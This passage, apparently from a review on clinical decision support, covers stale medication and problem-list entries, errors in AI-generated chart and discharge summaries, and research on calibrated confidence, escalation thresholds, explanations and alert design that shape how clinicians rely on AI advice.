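Disagreement was much less common for heart and circulation drugs (15.2%) than for painkillers (44.2%), probably because people take heart and circulation drugs daily and painkillers when they need them. The entry for apixaban may therefore be fairly reliable, but the record may miss anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which patients can buy without a prescription. Apixaban's label warns that these painkillers add to the risk of bleeding. About 61% of the Dutch patients took at least one non-prescription medicine, though only nine took an anti-inflammatory painkiller by mouth.

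Pharmacy lists also contain errors. *Discrepancies in patients' medication lists from pharmacies in Sweden* reports interviews with 327 patients before the country introduced a national medication list. Of these patients, 39.4% had a prescription on their printed list that was no longer current, 33.6% had a duplicate, 19.0% had a wrong dose and 32.4% had a medicine missing.

Missing medicines were the larger problem in two studies of liver patients. *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting* compared a Dutch hospital's records with what 64 patients used and found at least one discrepancy for 57.8% of them. *Medication Discrepancies and Regimen Complexity in Decompensated Cirrhosis* found that the patient's account and the record differed on 79.4% of 919 medicines. A panel of clinicians rated 30% of those differences as carrying a high risk of harm.

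| Record | On the record but apparently not in use | In use but not on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish pharmacy lists | 264 | 157 |
| Dutch liver transplant clinic | 23 | 58 |
| Cirrhosis patients | 119 | 298 |

The pattern makes sense because a pharmacy keeps a prescription on file after the patient stops the drug, whereas a hospital clinic may never hear of a drug that a general practitioner started. Doctors should therefore check a pharmacy list mainly for drugs the patient has stopped taking, and a hospital list mainly for missing drugs. The figure of 119 probably includes some drugs that patients took but forgot to mention.

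Records become less reliable when patients move between institutions. *Medication Reconciliation during Transitions of Care Across Institutions* examined 383 hospital discharges in Houston between January 2022 and March 2023, in which the hospital and the patients' clinics used different record systems. When researchers compared active ingredients, a typical pair of lists from the same system overlapped by 94% to 100%, and a typical pair from different systems by only 29% to 35%. Many of the differences were not errors, because a specialist might have changed a drug in between or the hospital might have stocked a substitute. The high overlap within one system also does not show that its lists were accurate, because the researchers took the hospital's admission and discharge lists from a single discharge summary, and every drug marked as unchanged appeared on both. Discharge messages took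 an average of 14.4 hours to reach the clinics, but one took 58 days.

Problem lists, which set out a patient's diagnoses, are neglected in the same way, though there is less data on the extent. Tang's audit found that they often kept problems resolved long ago and lacked new ones, but it gives no rate. *Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record* (2012) names the build-up of minor and inactive problems as one of the lists' three main faults. *Assessing the accuracy of an inter-institutional automated patient-specific health problem list* (2010) notes that few systems let clinicians separate resolved problems from active ones.

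*A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* points out that many decision-support rules depend on accurate, coded entries in the problem list. The apixaban label rules out the drug for patients with active bleeding. If the woman's problem list still showed a bleeding ulcer as active four years after it healed, the software could advise against a drug she needs.

Copying notes spreads such errors. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next without editing it, and the copied text then has the new note's date. A copied sentence may still be true, so even a reliable count of copied text would not show how much of it was out of date.

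### How clinicians test whether an entry still holds

A recent note can contain outdated information. The latest note in the chart of Tang's patient still listed the old medicines. A doctor needs to know when someone last confirmed the information, which may be long before the date of the note. The source also matters, because a cardiologist's plan for a heart drug deserves more weight than a list that another department has carried forward.

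Some facts in the record also go out of date faster than others. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) describes an AI system that gives less weight to a two-year-old medication list but full weight to an allergy entry of any age. For apixaban, the woman's weight and creatinine need rechecking, but her date of birth does not.

Doctors can also check the date of the last reconciliation, when someone compared the list with what the patient takes and corrected it. If the patient has seen a specialist since then, the list may be out of date. Tang's clinic asked its software supplier for a flag that would appear whenever a patient had attended since the list was last changed. The supplier estimated six to twelve months for the work. In the meantime, nurses began reviewing patients' medicines when they weighed them before each appointment.

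A call to the pharmacy showed that Tang's patient had not refilled her diltiazem and that her latest metoprolol prescription was for a lower dose. A dispensing history is good evidence that a patient has stopped a drug if she would otherwise have run out of it. It is weaker evidence that she is taking a drug, and it may omit drugs she bought over the counter or got from another pharmacy.

Agreement between two parts of a record is reassuring only if they are independent. The latest note and the medication list for Tang's patient agreed, but both were wrong. A measurement is better evidence than a second copy of the list. For example, if the list includes warfarin but a clotting test shows no effect, the patient may not be taking it. The slow heartbeat of Tang's patient was also such a measurement, and the cardiologist had changed her treatment because of it.

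Only the patient or someone close to her can say what she takes at home, but how the clinician asks can affect the answer. Bosch-Lenders and colleagues told visiting nurses not to use the practice's list or suggest answers. A doctor who reads out the list and asks whether it is right encourages the patient to say yes, and never learns about any drugs missing from it. Patients' own accounts can also have gaps, as with the woman in the emergency department, so the doctor may also need to check the packets or ask the pharmacy.

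There seems to be little research on how clinicians judge whether an entry is still current, and eye tracking answers only part of the question. In *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, King, Cooper and colleagues (2020) used it in intensive care to help software learn which data doctors need, because record systems show large amounts of data with little prioritization. *Clinicians' Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters*, from February 2026, notes that gaze can reveal which parts of a record clinicians read fully and which they overlook. But people can look at an item without taking it in. *Using Eye Trackers for Usability Evaluation of Health Information Technology*, a 2015 review, cites a user who missed information even though the eye tracker showed they had looked at it. A tracker could show that the woman's doctor looked at "64 kg", and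 perhaps at the date beside it, but not whether she considered if the weight was still correct.

### What pharmacists add

Pharmacists can apply several of these tests together. In *Intervention for a correct medication list and medication use in older adults*, a feasibility study, a research pharmacist reviewed the hospital and national medication lists and discussed with each patient what they took at home. The pharmacist then agreed the correct list with the discharging doctor and deleted from the national list any prescriptions the patient should no longer use. Two weeks after discharge, a pharmacist interviewed the patient again. The method covers all four facts, because the doctor decides what the patient still needs and the second interview shows whether the patient is taking the medicines as agreed.

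*Pharmacist–Physician Collaboration to Improve the Accuracy of Medication Information* measured how a similar partnership affected discharge summaries in four aged care wards. In 2014, before the partnership began, 18 of 41 patients (44%) had a clinically significant error in the medication list. This fell to five of 42 (12%) in 2015, then rose to 18 of 76 (24%) in 2017. The rise could be due to chance, though the patients in 2017 also had more changes to their medicines. The audits had no control group, so something other than the partnership may have contributed to the improvement.

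Even so, two years later, one patient in four left with a significant error. A pharmacist's list is also current only as of the day of the interview. It would have given the woman's doctor a more accurate record of the medicines she was taking 14 months ago, but it would not have improved the doctor's information about her current weight.

### What an AI summary does to dates

A doctor with five minutes may read an AI summary instead of the chart. The summary might describe this patient as an "81-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, weight 64 kg, creatinine 1.3." Every item comes from the record, but the weight was measured last year and the summary omits the date, which would have prompted the doctor to weigh the patient again. If the doctor pastes the summary into today's note, the old weight appears under today's date, and the next summary may treat it as recent.

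*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the related example of a summary that presents an old medicine as current. This error can misrepresent the patient's treatment even when the text is fluent and mostly accurate. A model that receives only the coded medication list also cannot detect that a cardiologist stopped a drug if the change is recorded only in a written note. The instructions in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* limited the model to current problems, but no model can follow such an instruction reliably if the list shows a stopped drug as active.

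Keeping the dates in a medication list helps the reader notice entries that may be out of date. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) compares ways of presenting medication lists to language models, and its example lists keep each drug's status and prescription date. One of them shows clopidogrel, which makes clots less likely, as active with a prescription date of December 2014, in a history that runs to October 2025. That date would prompt a doctor to ask whether the patient still took the drug, whereas a summary that read "takes clopidogrel" would not. The answer would matter if she were considering apixaban, because its label warns that drugs like clopidogrel add to the risk of bleeding.

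### Errors in AI summaries and discharge drafts

Researchers have mostly tested AI summaries on accounts of a hospital stay, which the next doctor uses to learn what changed and why. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied 100 admissions to NYU Langone hospitals in December 2023. For each admission, they had the account written by the patient's doctors and a draft from an AI tool built into the record system. Ten junior doctors edited the accounts without being told whether doctors or the AI had written them. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each account. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions.

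The junior doctors changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text. The senior doctors found that the edited AI versions were more complete but contained somewhat more false statements. When judging false statements, they preferred the doctors' version in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in 129. They rated the doctors' version only slightly better in 43 of those 52.

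Small and colleagues take the lighter editing as a sign that the AI drafts were better. It could also mean that the editors read them less critically, and the paper lists automation bias among the possible reasons for the extra errors. Three minutes is also very little time. The study did not count errors before editing, so it cannot show whether the editors missed more of the errors in the AI drafts or had more to find.

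The senior doctors attributed many of the false statements to awkward wording and to events in the wrong order. The tool summarised each note, combined those summaries into one for each day, and then summarised the differences between one day and the next. Small and colleagues say that summarising summaries in this way often put events in the wrong order. The tool worked in stages because its models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, could take in only a limited amount of text. Newer models can take in much more, so this cause of error should matter less now.

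Studies at other hospitals have found that AI summaries tend to leave things out. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a San Francisco study of 100 hospital stays, found that AI narratives were similar in quality to doctors' but more likely to contain errors, though the errors had little potential for harm. *Researchers*, a Healthcare Innovation news report on the study, adds that the extra errors were mainly omissions and inaccuracies, and that doctors invented facts as often as the AI did. In a Dutch hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that AI summaries were less complete than doctors', with no clear difference in correctness. The AI summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' 204, so the AI summaries may be less complete partly because they are shorter.

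An omission can make a record seem more current than it is. If a summary mentions apixaban but leaves out the plan to repeat the creatinine test, the prescription looks settled.

*CARE* (2026) cites published omission rates from 3–4% in controlled settings to 47% in evaluations of whole visits. Part of the gap may arise because some researchers counted missing facts and others counted summaries with at least one fact missing. If a summary needed 20 facts and the AI had a 3.5% chance of leaving out each one, about half of all summaries would lack at least one. A hospital that compares products on these rates should first find out whether each rate is per fact or per summary.

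Stanford researchers had an AI draft summaries overnight in routine care for the 11 senior doctors of one hospital unit, who could use, edit or ignore them, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. The ten-week pilot, published in May 2026, found little risk to safety. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries* mentions some omissions and inaccuracies but few invented facts. However, the safety reports came from the doctors, who could report only the errors they noticed. They could easily overlook an old fact presented as current, because it was once true.

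### Whether links to the source help

Linking each statement to the record entry it is based on should make checking quicker. NYU Langone and its software supplier added such links after their study, but Small and colleagues do not report whether doctors found more errors afterwards.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a tool that has had links from the start. Scout, built at Duke University's health system, searches a patient's record and attaches a citation to every claim. Twenty clinicians and other staff each completed five cases with Scout and five with the record alone, averaging 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it. Senior doctors who did not know which method had produced each answer scored accuracy from 0 to 10, and scores were 0.2 points higher with Scout (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.6). Scout therefore saved time without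 noticeably reducing accuracy. But the comparison cases were completed without AI, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the links from that of the search. Separating them would require giving two groups the same AI answers, with links for only one group.

Gao and colleagues checked 187 claims that Scout had made about five patients and found four that were wrong and another two that were true but lacked a proper citation. One of the two main kinds of error was outdated information that a newer entry contradicted. Links are poorly suited to catching this kind, because a doctor who clicked on "64 kg" would find a real entry with that weight and might take the claim as confirmed. To learn whether the weight is still current, she would have to notice the date and look for a newer entry, so a tool that displayed the date beside the claim might help her more than one that only linked to the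 entry.

Citations can even make doctors less careful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians abandoned right answers far more often when the model's wrong advice came with a supporting citation. But Scout's users did not seem complacent. They rated their own performance slightly lower with the tool than without it, although their answers were no worse.

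### Tests of order and timing

To choose the right dose from a long record, a model must find the latest value, and several kinds of test are relevant to this. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) draws on TIMER-Bench, which tests whether a model keeps to the period a question covers, detects trends and puts events in the right order. The rubric also assesses whether the model links a patient's course over time to treatment decisions, but this part still needs separate validation. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, this would mean detecting that her weight was falling towards 60 kg and requesting a new measurement before the next renewal.

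Models still have trouble putting clinical events in order. In *CRAFT* (2026), GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, arranged the events in 3,166 clinical narratives. Depending on the method, it got the whole sequence exactly right in 26% to 36% of them. This is a strict standard, because one misplaced event makes the whole sequence wrong. The best method's rank correlation of 0.58 implies that roughly four out of five pairs of events were in the right order. That may be good enough for a general account of an illness, but reversing "started diltiazem" and "stopped diltiazem" can matter a great deal.

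Long histories seem to be harder for AI to summarize. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians judged 97 of 104 AI summaries of hospital records accurate, but found them weaker on how events related over long periods.

A model can also pick the wrong value even when the right one is in the record. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a case in which three AI memory systems, asked for a patient's most recent laboratory value, returned an earlier one from the same hospital stay. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is general. Such systems often search for text that resembles the question, and an old creatinine result resembles it as closely as a new one. Always choosing the newest entry would not work for medicines, because a new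 drug may replace an old one or be added to it.

Better retrieval would have helped Tang's patient, whose record contained the cardiologist's decision, but not the woman on apixaban, because 64 kg is the latest weight in her record. For her, a system could report that the weight is 14 months old and 4 kg above the threshold, and prompt the clinician to weigh her again before it recommends a dose.

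## What helps clinicians accept good advice and catch bad advice

A doctor prompted to weigh the patient knows exactly what to check. Most attempts to improve reliance are less specific. They show how confident the system is, explain its advice, ask the doctor to decide first, redesign the alerts or train the staff. Any of these can seem to work because it makes clinicians follow less advice, both good and bad, which reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. Clinicians' judgment improves only if they accept good advice or reject bad advice more often, without an equal decline in the other.

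Such measures improved appropriate reliance in seven of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Nearly all the participants were novices, so trials with clinicians are more relevant here.

### Calibrated confidence and thresholds

A system has calibrated confidence if its recommendations at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, those at 60% are right 60% of the time, and so on. Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how far a system falls short of this. To calculate it, researchers group recommendations by stated confidence, find the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The table uses 100 invented apixaban recommendations.

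| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is (60 × 5 + 30 × 10 + 10 × 0) ÷ 100, or 6 percentage points.

A system can have a low calibration error and still give confidence figures that are not useful. The system here is right 81 times in 100, so if it gave 81% confidence for every recommendation, its calibration error would be zero, but the figure would not help the doctor decide which ones to check. The average can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. The 60 recommendations at 95% confidence might include 50 for fairly fit patients, 49 of them right, and ten for frail patients, only five of them right.

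A clinic can set the system to give a recommendation only when its confidence is at or above a chosen level, and otherwise to pass the case to a clinician.

| Threshold | Recommendations given | Wrong recommendations given | Cases passed to a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 6 | 40 |
| 80% | 90 | 15 | 10 |
| 60% | 100 | 19 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% gives the clinician 30 fewer cases to review but lets through nine more errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the errors harm patients, so the same threshold cannot suit every drug.

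The checking rule put the harm of a wrong statin renewal at 2 units and of a wrong apixaban dose at 60. Suppose that passing a case to a clinician costs 0.3 units of time, that the clinician then errs in 3% of cases, and that nobody checks the recommendations the system gives. Escalating is worthwhile when:

(1 − confidence) × harm > 0.3 + 0.03 × harm

This gives a threshold of 82% for the statin and 96.5% for apixaban. A single threshold of 90% would work badly for both. It would escalate a statin renewal at 85% confidence, with a loss of 0.36 units, when accepting it would have an average loss of 0.30. It would also let through an apixaban dose at 92% confidence, with an average loss of 4.8 units, when escalating would reduce the loss to 2.1. Both thresholds assume that the confidence is calibrated. If the system stated 97% confidence for doses that were right only 92% of the time, the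 apixaban threshold would let them through even though they should be escalated.

Some evidence suggests that doctors can use signals of how reliable AI advice is. In a randomised trial, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which had deliberate errors in the recommendations. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a percentage and a traffic light based on the average rating from three language models. That group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher. Because the group saw both cues together, the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case ratings.

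### Two reasons for low confidence

A system's recommendation may be uncertain because two treatments are about equally good or because its data included few patients like this one, and the doctor should respond differently in each case. For the woman choosing between sertraline and bupropion, even a better model might rate the drugs about equally, so the doctor should ask her which side effects she minds most. For a pregnant woman with severe kidney disease, the doctor should consult a specialist, who may know the right dose even though the system has little data on similar patients.

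A confidence figure of 55% could describe either situation. A lack of similar training cases can also make a model's confidence much too high, because the model may extend a pattern from common patients to a rare one. Developers can check for this separately, for example by measuring how closely the patient resembles those in the training data. The sepsis system tested by Sivaraman and colleagues already compares each patient with the most similar past cases, so it could in principle warn the doctor when even those are not very similar.

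Showing physicians several plausible treatments doesn't necessarily help them choose. Sivaraman and colleagues randomly assigned their 228 critical care physicians to see a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The researchers expected the lists to leave physicians more room for their own reasoning. Physicians with options to consider chose one of the best treatments 47.9% of the time, almost the same as without AI (47.1%). They moved towards the listed treatments whether the list was good or poor. Physicians with options to avoid chose one of the best treatments 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation (56.3%). They also tended to avoid good treatments that the AI had wrongly listed.

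One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." The list showed that the choice was close but gave no reason to prefer one option. In the antidepressant example, the separate figures for remission and side effects do give one.

### When the system withholds its advice

Developers often estimate the benefit of escalation by assuming that a clinician who receives no advice will decide as if the AI did not exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician chose treatments for patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, which is treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease,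 treated with steroids. A patient could have any combination of the three, and the AI scored each separately.

Clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, one group saw every score, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. The table covers only the conditions the AI got wrong and a few it got right but whose scores the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect system.

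| | Right treatment decisions | Treated when treatment was not needed | Untreated when treatment was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong scores shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong scores withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment but did not help the patients who went without treatment they needed. Clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia score as a sign that the patient did not have pneumonia, particularly if the screen showed a high score for heart failure, even though they had ticked a box confirming that a withheld score might or might not point to the condition. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

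The rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by two points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference statistically, and the experienced users were older and more often physicians. The researchers also knew the true diagnoses, so they could choose which scores to withhold better than a real system could.

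Escalation can turn commission errors into omission errors. If a system declines to suggest an apixaban dose because the recorded weight is out of date, a busy doctor might leave the patient without a prescription. A message with the reason and a reminder that the patient still needs a decision about anticoagulation might prevent this, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test such wording.

### Why explanations persuade as well as inform

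An explanation helps a doctor catch an error if it contains something she can check. If the advice is "Reduce the dose because the patient is over 80 and weighs 58 kg", she can confirm the age and weight. But software can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, and a doctor who finds them convincing is worse off than if she had seen only the answer.

The largest recent comparison, led from Columbia University, is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It showed people photographs of skin conditions with an AI's diagnosis and its confidence. Some participants saw only this, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The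 Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them.

| Lay participants' change in accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

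The written explanations made lay people follow the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong, which reduced under-reliance but increased over-reliance. Because the AI was usually right, these participants still gained the most overall, at 7.7 points compared with 4.8, and their average accuracy hid the increase in over-reliance. On these figures, written explanations would do more good than harm compared with the diagnosis alone, as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

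GPT-4V had to justify whatever diagnosis the AI had made. When the AI mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's slightly uneven shape, border and colour as signs of cancer. Such features were often partly present, so the explanations contained few outright fabrications for a reader to catch.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named their three most likely diagnoses for each image. This task was much harder, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised that accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice barely lowered it. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them from wrong advice, and Columbia DBMI also describes expertise as protective.

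The physicians' low unaided accuracy may explain part of that protection. Each physician saw about two or three wrong AI diagnoses. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have got only about 0.3 of those cases right unaided, so wrong advice had little chance to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The false-reliance study was a harder test of resistance because its physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own. They gave up about a third of the right answers that the model contradicted.

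Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted a participant as deferential if the participant diagnosed some images correctly when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. This fits other evidence that inexperience makes people more vulnerable to wrong advice, but the definition mixes deference with lack of skill. A student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnosis and substituted another wrong one could still count as deferential.

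Written explanations added the least to physicians' accuracy, at 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis and confidence alone. Zewe's news article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without an explanation, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A clearer benefit of the explanations was that physicians who read them were better at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

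Explanations designed to resemble specialists' own reasoning have helped them modestly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), such explanations significantly raised clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. In a later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, accuracy rose from 79.9% with AI advice without explanations to 82.7% with explanations, though 20 of the dermatologists did worse with them.

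Citations are a kind of explanation that doctors can check, and the answers they support are more likely to be right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, the model was right on 92.9% of questions when physicians judged that a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% when they judged that none did. Physicians therefore had good reason to trust supported answers more, but they trusted them too much and often abandoned a right answer for a wrong one that seemed well supported.

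A visible chain of reasoning seems to have a similar limit. It can expose a wrong answer when the reasoning is bad, but a wrong answer with plausible reasoning remains hard to catch. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians to rank AI outputs by how far they would rely on them. In 49 of 50 cases where they had rejected the AI's reasoning as circular or invented, they also declined to rank its conclusion first. But physicians still trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some right ones.

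### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people skim explanations, designers can try to make them think first by asking for a decision before showing the advice, imposing a delay or requiring a second look. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known test in 2021, with lay participants. According to Bjelogrlic and colleagues' summary of the findings, people often use low-effort shortcuts instead of analysing the AI's explanations, and cognitive forcing helps only by making the system less pleasant to use.

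Xu and colleagues had half of their participants diagnose each image alone before seeing the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden. Physicians' final accuracy was much the same either way. The share of deferential physicians rose most, by 19 percentage points, when a written explanation came first. With 153 physicians spread over eight versions of the experiment, that is about four people. Columbia DBMI nevertheless concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first."

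A 2026 randomised trial gives little support to such a firm rule. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US clinicians diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group answered first, using conventional resources, and then saw the AI's analysis. In both groups, the software then set out where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with arguments for and against each diagnosis.

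| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between seeing the AI's advice first and answering first could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This makes sense for an AI that was usually right, since earlier research suggests that people defend an answer they have already given. Among clinicians who answered first, scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they saw the advice. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so the trial is better evidence on under-reliance than on over-reliance.

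The explicit comparison may have helped more than the order. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, access to an ordinary version of GPT-4 brought no clear benefit. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement. But the two trials had different participants, and every clinician in the new trial gave the model the full case, which removed one likely reason for the lack of clear benefit in the earlier trial.

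When clinicians answer first, their answers can also influence the AI. In a sample of the cases, the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, compared with 3% when the AI had. If a doctor enters the wrong dose of apixaban, the AI might therefore agree instead of correcting it. Developers could avoid this by having the model answer before it receives the doctor's answer.

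Clinicians took longer when they decided before seeing the AI's advice. Cases averaged 631 seconds when the AI's advice came first and 688 when the clinician decided first, or 723 after the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions. At 92 extra seconds each, 40 prescriptions would take about another hour. Writing down a dose takes much less time than working out three diagnoses, but doctors would still have good reason to reserve deciding first for high-risk drugs. Time pressure could also make deciding first less effective. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found that wrong advice turned a correct judgment into a wrong one in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this clearly more frequent, but participants in a hurry appeared to move closer to the wrong answer.

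### Tiered and suppressed alerts

Alerts make clinicians check a decision again, but clinicians soon stop checking if every alert interrupts them in the same way. Tiered alerts reserve the strongest interruption for the greatest danger. Software might block a combination that is almost never justified, ask for a reason before allowing one that is sometimes justified, and show a minor interaction as a note that needs no response. Penda's green, yellow and red results worked on this principle.

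Software can also suppress an alert when a recent test result makes it unnecessary. Lisinopril and spironolactone, two drugs for the heart and blood pressure, can together raise potassium to a dangerous level, so an alert may recommend a blood test. If the patient has taken both for months and had a normal result last week, the alert adds little. The software should still show the alert if the only normal result is from 14 months ago or from before the patient started the second drug. Safe suppression therefore depends on an up-to-date record.

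Acceptance rates are a poor way to judge such changes, because they can rise without anyone behaving differently. Suppose a doctor sees 50 alerts a week and accepts two. If the software stops showing 40 that she would have overridden, her acceptance rate rises from 4% to 20%, although she still accepts the same two. The acceptance rate was 40% in the primary care practices that had screened out unimportant warnings, compared with about 8% in the hospital study of interaction alerts. Some of that gap may come from the removal of unimportant warnings rather than from closer attention to the rest.

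An alert system should be judged by how many real dangers clinicians act on. Suppose a doctor gets 50 alerts a week, two of them serious, and reads one in ten. She will read a serious alert about once every five weeks. If the software cut the total to ten, kept both serious alerts, and she read six of the ten, she would read more than one serious alert a week on average. Even if the software wrongly suppressed one of the two, she would still read serious alerts more often than before. But she might then miss the danger that the suppressed alert would have warned her about, an omission error that paying more attention to alerts could not prevent.

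The effect of stronger interruptions is better measured. The near-blocking warfarin alert in the Philadelphia trial greatly reduced overrides, but it also obstructed some justified overrides and delayed urgent treatment. A tiered system limits these harms only if very few alerts are in the top tier.

### Training and feedback

Teaching clinicians about AI has not been shown to make them good at spotting its errors. The trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues still did worse with flawed advice. At Geneva University Hospitals, Bjelogrlic and colleagues briefed their panel for up to 20 minutes on how AI explanations work and where they fail. The briefing did not substantially change how much transparency participants wanted, although the workshops did not measure reliance.

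Knowing more about AI may simply make people more sceptical. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, the clinicians most familiar with machine learning rarely chose the recommended drug, although most of the recommendations were right. Training that had this effect would replace over-reliance with under-reliance. Practice with cases may work better than lectures, because clinicians have to tell good advice from bad. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that combines both. Second-year medical students hear a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then use a web application with a built-in chatbot.

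Feedback on real cases can change how clinicians behave. Penda's peer rankings seem to have done so, but they also rewarded clinicians for satisfying the software when it was wrong. Showing doctors what happened to their patients isn't enough to make them catch bad advice, since the physicians in experiments by Vinas and colleagues saw every outcome and still believed the AI's false labels.

Better feedback would use cases that an independent pharmacist or doctor had reviewed, and would report separately how often each clinician rejected sound advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. The second rate would take a long time to measure. A doctor who sees 20 apixaban recommendations a month, of which 5% are wrong, would see about 12 wrong ones in a year, too few to show whether she was improving. A clinic could pool the results of several doctors, or give each of them simulated prescriptions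 with planted errors. Simulated errors would provide practice much sooner, but doctors who expected them would probably be more alert than on an ordinary working day.

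## Which prescriptions AI may handle without a clinician's approval

Training and feedback can help clinicians who decide whether to accept each recommendation, but they can't help when a system prescribes without a clinician. The important choice then comes earlier, when a regulator or clinic decides which drugs and patients the system may handle. If that choice is wrong, a bad prescription may go unnoticed until it has harmed the patient.

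### What prescribers would allow

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority on whether they would support AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the rest were nurse practitioners.

| Prescription | Support, non-complex patients | Support, complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
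| Refill of a high-risk drug | About 5% or less | About 5% or less |
| New prescription, low-risk or high-risk drug | About 5% or less | About 5% or less |

The clinicians distinguished between drugs and between patients, as the checking rule would suggest, and also between new prescriptions and refills. A new prescription requires the AI to judge whether the drug suits the patient, which a clinician has already done for a refill. Only about 32 of the 136 clinicians favoured letting AI handle even the most popular category without approval.

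About two-thirds of respondents (67.4%) said they would not let AI prescribe without escalation when its confidence is low. Some of them might not allow it even with escalation.

LaRocco and colleagues also asked respondents to compare the safety of two kinds of escalation with no escalation, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. Escalation based on calibrated confidence averaged 3.71 and escalation based on uncalibrated confidence averaged 2.06, so respondents thought uncalibrated escalation was less safe than none. They could be right only if it made people less watchful, because even uncalibrated escalation sends some wrong prescriptions to a clinician. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to be mainly responsible for setting the confidence threshold.

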